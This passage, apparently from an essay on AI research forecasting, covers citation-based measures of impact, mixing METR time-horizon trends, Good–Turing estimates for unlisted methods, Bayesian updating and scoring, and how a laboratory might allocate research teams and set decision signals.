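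Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes two other major results from the same week. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. That question, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the 1970s. Three researchers used AI to find the first deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the lowest total edge weight.

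Something similar had happened to another complexity theorist, Lance Fortnow, in October. He had drafted a blog post about recent progress, including the answer to a question that went back to his doctoral thesis. Before he published it, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) put the news first and introduced his draft as a post about "far less important results".

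A result's rank can fall when more results are published, even if their average quality stays the same. A result better than 99% of others will have about one result ahead of it in a year that produces 100, and about ten in a year that produces 1,000. A forecaster who predicts that a paper will be among the year's best is therefore also predicting how many other good papers will appear.

Usefulness depends less on the competition. A faster algorithm saves the same computing time however much attention it gets, unless a better one replaces it. In October, for example, OpenAI published a slightly faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, and in November it published a much faster one. Later work can also make a result more important. OpenAI's October algorithm for multiplying matrices took about *n*^2.25 steps, the lowest exponent known at the time, and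 in November OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower one.

Wang and colleagues name late surges in citations as a limit of their model. Older papers on superconductivity gained citations after physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s, and Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks became widely cited about four decades after they published it. Nobody could have predicted either surge from the papers' early citations.

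### Whether citations measure fashion

Some critics object that citations measure fashion more than importance. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites an estimate, based on repeated misprints, that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. If many papers give the same wrong page number for a source, most of their authors probably copied the reference. The article argues that random copying could also explain the differences between scientists that Sinatra and colleagues attribute to *Q*.

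Copying can produce large differences between equally good papers. Suppose two papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the citations so far. In the long run every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one paper ends up with more than 90% of the citations.

However, a scientist who copies a reference may still have read the paper. Citations also aren't entirely luck, since authors' rankings and the text of a new paper both help predict them. This answers only part of the objection, because authors know which topics are fashionable and a program can learn this from abstracts.

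A stronger reply would compare citations with another measure of value. The two measures agree for the transformer, whose paper is among the most cited in the field and which greatly improved efficiency in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. But one famous success is weak evidence about ordinary papers. A fairer test would take a random sample of methods, some highly cited and some almost ignored, and measure how much each improves a current model.

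## How to build a forecast and make decisions with it

Laboratories and funders have to plan next year's research long before anyone can tell which results will matter. Suppose that in late November 2026 a laboratory asks how much METR's time horizon will rise over the next twelve months, and which kind of method will produce most of the increase. The highest horizon METR has measured for a public model is 27 hours. The laboratory's probabilities are illustrative, but the steps would be the same with real ones.

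### Mixing trends

Kinniment and colleagues found a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with an average of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The laboratory doesn't know whether the latest rate will last, so it weights three rates instead of choosing one.

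| Doubling time | Weight | Rise in 12 months | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 50% | 10-fold | 272 hours |
| 5 months | 30% | 5.3-fold | 143 hours |
| 7 months | 20% | 3.3-fold | 89 hours |

The fastest rate gets half the weight because it is the most recent, and because forecasters were slow to accept earlier accelerations. Even if one of these trends continues, the horizon won't land exactly on it. With decades of data, the error formula for older technologies would give the size of the miss. The laboratory assumes a typical miss of half a doubling, a factor of 1.4. The chance that the rise will be smaller than some value *x* is then a weighted average of the chances under the three trends:

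$$F(x) = 0.5\,F_{3.6}(x) + 0.3\,F_{5}(x) + 0.2\,F_{7}(x)$$

This average reaches 50% at a 6.9-fold rise, which is the median forecast. It reaches 10% at a 3.0-fold rise and 90% at a 13.5-fold rise, which are the ends of the 80% interval.

That interval is too narrow, because METR's measurements are also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) put the upper end of its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times its best estimate, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6 doublings. The rise depends on two measurements, one now and one in a year. If their errors are independent, the total typical error is

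$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 1 \text{ doubling}$$

The median barely changes, at 6.7-fold (about 180 hours), but the 80% interval widens to 2.3- to 19-fold (roughly 60 to 515 hours).

Some errors cancel out. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise the horizons by 28–47%. If the starting and final horizons rose by the same percentage, their ratio wouldn't change. But a new set of tasks could change the final horizon without changing the starting one, so the question should require METR to remeasure the starting model on the new tasks.

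The mix also contains no trend faster than the current one, although AI's growing share of AI research could produce one. A doubling time of 2.5 months, for example, would give a 28-fold rise. If the laboratory gives this faster trend a 10% weight, taking five percentage points from each of the two slower trends, the median rises from 6.7 to 7.9 and the top of the interval from 19 to 26.

Forecasters can mix methods as well as rates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, three forecasters estimated when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. Each forecaster weighted three estimates: one based on time horizons, one on how much AI speeds up programmers, and one on revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise treats agreement between independent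 trends as a reason for confidence. However, the three methods in the timelines update were only partly independent, because they all fed into the same model of AI progress.

A forecaster should also check whether the measure can reach the predicted value. Epoch AI found that some forecasts for RE-Bench exceeded 1.82, roughly the highest average score its tasks allow. Time horizons have no such maximum, but they may lose their meaning. Cotra points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that people can usually split a month of work into smaller pieces. A system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on projects of any size, though Cotra doubts that this would fully work. The median forecast of 180 hours is more than a month of full-time work, so the question needs a backup measure.

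If the laboratory wants to know how many engineers to hire, it should forecast AI's success on its own engineers' tasks, which may not follow the trend in METR's graph. Naam reports that the length of tasks AI could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of that graph implied.

### Leaving room for an unlisted method

To forecast the source of the gain, the laboratory lists the kinds of advance that produced past gains. It also needs a probability for something not on the list. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while breaking German codes in the Second World War:

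$$\text{chance that the next case is a new type} \approx \frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{all cases}}$$

The formula works because each past case can be treated as if it were the new one. Its type is missing from the other cases only if that type occurred once, so the share of such cases estimates how often a new case will be of a new type. The table applies the formula to 12 hypothetical advances. Four types occurred once, so the unlisted share is 4/12, or a third. The known types divide the remaining two-thirds in proportion to their counts.

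| Type of advance | Past cases | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | 4 | 22% |
| Better training data | 2 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 11% |
| New architecture | 1 | 6% |
| New optimiser | 1 | 6% |
| Longer reasoning before answering | 1 | 6% |
| Use of software tools | 1 | 6% |
| Something else | 0 | 33% |

The unlisted share depends heavily on how the laboratory defines its categories. If it merges architectures and optimisers into "network design", only two categories occurred once, and the share falls to 17%. If it instead splits better data into filtered data and artificial data, with one case each, the share rises to 50%. Treating every advance as its own category would raise it to 100%. A practical rule is to separate two methods only if the laboratory would hire different people or buy different equipment for them.

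Twelve cases are also very few. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate at about 0.6 divided by the number of cases. With 12 cases, the typical error is up to 23 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 10% or 55%. Reducing the worst-case error to 5 points would take nearly 250 cases. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) also shows that, without assumptions about how common the types are, no method can guarantee a small relative error in its estimate of the unseen share, however much data it has, so an estimate of 3% might be three times too high.

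The formula also assumes that the future resembles the sample. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) states the usual version of this assumption, that the cases are a random sample from one unknown distribution. Machine learning advances don't meet it, because researchers copy whatever worked last, the main source of gains changed around the end of 2024, and AI systems that now propose experiments may favour different methods from those people chose. A list made from memory also leaves out forgotten advances.

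For a longer plan, the laboratory can estimate how many new types will appear among several advances. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) describes the Good–Toulmin estimate, an extension of the same idea. For the next six advances, half as many as in the sample, it gives

$$0.5 \times 4 - 0.5^2 \times 2 - 0.5^4 \times 1 \approx 1.4$$

new types. The 4, 2 and 1 are the numbers of types seen once, twice and four times. Multiplying six advances by one-third would give 2, but that counts a new type again each time it reappears.

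None of this directly identifies the source of next year's gain, because a new type of advance may contribute little at first, and the main source can stay the same for years, as pre-training did. The laboratory therefore gives reinforcement learning, which it guesses is the current main source, a 70% chance of supplying most of next year's gain. It uses the Good–Turing share to divide the other 30%, giving 10% to an unlisted method and 20% to the other known methods.

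### Updating on evidence

Suppose a rival then releases a model with an unusually large jump in performance and refuses to say how it trained it. The laboratory thinks this would have a 40% chance of happening if an unlisted method were about to supply most of the gain, and a 10% chance otherwise. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of an unlisted method:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.10} = 31\%$$

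The probability of reinforcement learning falls from 70% to 54%, and that of the other known methods falls from 20% to 15%. The result depends on how often companies are secretive about ordinary improvements. If the evidence had a 30% chance of appearing without a new method, the probability of an unlisted method would rise only from 10% to 13%.

The laboratory updates the trend weights with the same rule. Suppose that after four months METR measures the best new model at 40 hours. The seven-month trend predicts almost exactly that, while the fastest trend predicts 58 hours. The laboratory multiplies each trend's weight by how likely the measurement would be if that trend were correct, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

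| Doubling time | Weight before | Weight after | Weight after, with precise measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 50% | 46% | 19% |
| 5 months | 30% | 32% | 43% |
| 7 months | 20% | 22% | 39% |

The third column accounts for the errors in METR's measurements, while the last column is based on a typical total error of only 0.3 doublings. Both use the same measurement, but a single noisy result should hardly change the forecast.

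For example, in January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% interval of about 15 to 40 hours. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours was much closer to her January forecast than to her March guess, although she had doubted that METR would be able to measure the true horizon at all.

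Lifland and colleagues updated a simulation model in much the same way after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. They kept only the simulations in which AI had accelerated progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In those, the median date at which a company would prefer AI researchers to human ones was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May. An acceleration that large was very unlikely in the model, so the results depend on its most unusual simulations, which are the least tested against past data.

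### Combining, recording and scoring

The laboratory should ask several people for forecasts before they discuss the question, then use the median, which was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast in the tournaments. In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported three forecasters' median dates for the coding milestone: November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Their combined median was therefore January 2029. But the dates by which they were 90% confident the milestone would be reached ranged from April 2030 to October 2070, and anyone planning for a late arrival would need to see that range as well.

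Those forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. To combine them with ordinary forecasts, the laboratory has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If a milestone has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 20%, the overall probability is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

The laboratory should then record probabilities that it can score. The mix of trends gives a 76% chance that the horizon will exceed 100 hours in November 2027, 45% for 200 hours and 17% for 400. If the result is 150 hours, the laboratory's average Brier score will be 0.096. Someone who used only the fastest trend and ignored measurement error would do worse, scoring 0.22. If the result is 300 hours, that person would score 0.018, better than the laboratory's 0.13. One outcome isn't enough to tell which method is better, so the laboratory should make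 similar forecasts every quarter. To score its forecast of the source, it could name three outside researchers in advance and have them vote on which type of method contributed most.

Predictions are much less informative without probabilities. The annual State of AI Report (2026) made 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, of which 31 were right, 8 partly right and 20 wrong. Its publishers grade the predictions themselves, but they give their reasons and point out that most of the predicted events were unlikely. A 53% success rate could reflect real skill, but without probabilities nobody can tell whether the predictions were overconfident. Five of the ten predictions from 2025 were only partly right, which suggests that the wording often left room for argument.

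### Correcting for past underestimation

Doubling every forecast to correct for how often forecasters have underestimated AI would have made some past forecasts worse. For example, in early 2025 ryan_greenblatt saw fairly strong arguments for very fast progress, which could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

Starting with the cause of the errors is safer. If past forecasts were too low because they gave too little weight to the recent trend, the laboratory should change the weights, then test the new method on the old questions. Only the error that remains needs a further correction. The laboratory's mix already gives half its weight to the fastest trend, so doubling the result as well could correct the same mistake twice.

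Suppose the new method would still have produced four forecasts that were too low, by 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.4 doublings, and one that was too high by 0.2. The average error is 0.64 doublings, which would justify raising forecasts by more than half. But if the first three all missed the arrival of reasoning models, they count as one error of about 1.0. The average of the three separate errors (1.0, 0.4 and −0.2) is 0.4, and with so few cases it could easily be off by 0.35. If lasting biases are usually about 0.35 doublings too, the best estimate of this method's lasting bias is roughly halfway between 0.4 and zero, or 0.2 doublings. Correcting for it would raise the median from 6.7-fold to 7.7-fold.

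Repeated revisions in the same direction can also be a sign of bias, because a forecaster who expects their next revision to bring a date closer should bring it closer now. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median date for the coding milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and by August it was November 2027. Two revisions in the same direction aren't enough to show bias, since new evidence can point the same way twice by chance.

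### Spreading research effort

Now suppose the laboratory has four teams and two directions. Direction A has a 30% chance of working and direction B an independent 15% chance. If all teams on a direction succeed or fail together, putting all four on A gives a 30% chance of any success. Putting two on each gives

$$1 - 0.70 \times 0.85 = 40.5\%$$

so a direction half as promising is still worth funding. The extra teams on A added nothing, because they would all have failed for the same reason.

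Concentration wins when the teams' results are independent, since each team is then another chance at the better direction. Most research is somewhere in between. A direction may be unworkable for everyone, but even if it is workable, some teams will fail. If it is workable with probability *q*, and each of *k* teams then succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success is

$$q\,[1 - (1-r)^k]$$

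For the middle column of the table, we assume that A has a 60% chance of being workable, B has a 30% chance, and each team has a 50% chance of success if its direction is workable. A single team still has a 30% chance of succeeding on A and a 15% chance on B.

| Teams on A and B | All succeed or fail together | Partly independent | Fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 30% | 56% | 76% |
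| 3 and 1 | 40.5% | 60% | 71% |
| 2 and 2 | 40.5% | 57% | 65% |

In the middle case, the best plan is to put three teams on A and one on B. Putting all four on one direction can also be best when a direction needs a minimum effort, as a very large training run does. If two teams would have only a 10% chance of success on A and a 5% chance on B, splitting the four teams evenly gives a 14.5% chance of at least one success, while putting all four on A still gives 30%. Within a direction, even a weak predictor of which ideas work can help a team decide what to try first.

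Evidence from real scientific laboratories also favours some exploration. *Exploit or Explore?* estimates that the labs it studied would have produced substantially less work and received substantially fewer citations if they had not explored. The estimate comes from simulations, so it depends on a model of how the labs learned from their results. It also doesn't show how much of its budget another laboratory should spend on exploring.

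### Choosing a plan when the list is incomplete

The laboratory can compare plans by estimating what each would be worth in different futures. The values in the table are invented. A plan's regret in a given future is how much less it is worth than the best plan for that future.

| Plan | Reinforcement learning stays ahead (70%) | Another known method leads (20%) | An unlisted method leads (10%) | Average value | Largest regret |
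|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All teams on reinforcement learning | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Teams split among known methods | 8 | 6 | 3 | 7.1 | 3 |
| Mostly open-ended research | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.4 | 6 |

Concentrating on reinforcement learning has the best average result, but splitting the teams is never much worse than the best plan. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation recommend looking for plans like the second, which they call robust. Analysts start with a candidate plan, simulate it in a very large number of futures, find the conditions in which it does badly, and revise it. They wait until then to ask how likely those conditions would have to be to justify a different plan.

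In this example, splitting the teams is worth more on average if the chance that reinforcement learning stays ahead is below about 63%, assuming the other two futures keep their two-to-one ratio. The laboratory would make the same choice at 70% or 85%, so it doesn't need to know which is right. The rival's secretive release would change that choice, because with the updated probabilities of 54%, 15% and 31%, splitting the teams is worth 6.2 on average and concentrating is worth 6.0.

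The main objection to robust planning is that analysts still have to choose the futures. Suppose they add one in which open-ended research is worth 12, splitting is worth 3 and concentrating is worth 1. The largest regret is then lowest for open-ended research, even if the added future has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Lempert's method does not require choosing by largest regret alone, but any rule that ignores probabilities has this problem. A simulation also cannot include a discovery that nobody has thought of, except as a vague future like the one in the last column of probabilities.

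In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt (2018) recommends that researchers who have chosen a project start with the parts that reveal the most per unit of time. Suppose a project has three necessary steps that a team can do in any order, and the team stops as soon as one fails.

| Step | Time | Chance of failure | Chance of failure per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the software | 2 weeks | 2% | 1% |
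| Test the central assumption | 3 weeks | 50% | 17% |
| Collect the data | 12 weeks | 60% | 5% |

The team spends 9.4 weeks on average if it starts with the step that has the highest chance of failure per week of work, 10.8 weeks if it starts with the quickest step, and 13.6 weeks if it starts with the step most likely to fail. The first order saves time because the team abandons bad projects sooner and can try something else.

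There is little evidence that this works in practice. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt reports making little progress for more than a year, then finishing a project every four months after adopting the approach, but other changes contributed too. The calculation also requires failure probabilities that researchers may not be able to estimate, since experts were poor at predicting which ideas would work. A quick test can also mislead, as a small experiment with the transformer would have. A team should therefore ask whether a failed test would rule out the idea or only the small version tested.

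Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two AI researchers, doubt that planning of this kind can produce major discoveries. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), they argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal rarely resemble the goal, so people who measure progress towards it will reject the steps they need. They recommend pursuing whatever is new and interesting instead. Graphics chips, now used to train neural networks, fit the argument because engineers originally designed them for video games.

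Stanley and Lehman also have experimental evidence from evolving control programs for simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. Selecting robots for getting near the exit produced one that solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting them only for ending up somewhere new did so in 39. But a maze has a limited number of places, so a search for new ones will probably find the exit eventually. The number of possible research ideas is practically unlimited, and most new ones are useless.

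Stanley and Lehman's historical examples leave out the interesting ideas that led nowhere. People are also poor judges of what is interesting, at least if ratings of untested ideas are a guide. Clear objectives have worked well in machine learning, as in the ImageNet competition and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work for modest goals, and raising a time horizon over twelve months with known methods is arguably a modest goal. Their advice applies better to the 10% chance of an unlisted method, because the laboratory can't assign a team to develop such a method. It could give a few researchers time and computation without a target, and judge them by whether other teams use what they find.

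### Signals that would change the plan

A laboratory should write down in advance which observations would change its plan, when it will check for them, and what it will do if it finds them. If it decides what counts as bad news only after seeing the results, it can always find a reason to continue.

| Signal | When to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The best published horizon is below 50 hours | End of May 2027 | Cut the weight on the fastest trend from 50% to 32% |
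| A rival makes an unusually large jump and won't explain its method | At each major release | Split the teams among known methods |
| Another known method beats reinforcement learning at two model sizes, by more at the larger size | Every quarter | Move one team to that method |
| METR stops publishing comparable horizons | Every quarter | Switch to the second measure |

The laboratory should also work out how often each signal would be a false alarm. Even if the 3.6-month trend continues, there is a 20% chance that the published horizon will be below 50 hours in May, because of measurement error and ordinary variation. Under the seven-month trend the chance is 51%. A result below 50 hours is therefore a reason to give the 3.6-month trend less weight, using Bayes' rule as in the table, but not to abandon it. Waiting for a second model's measurement would reduce false alarms but leave less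 time to act.

A signal is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. If the laboratory needs four months to build a new team and another four to get results, a signal in September 2027 can't affect the November outcome. For this forecast, the last review that could still change the outcome is in March.
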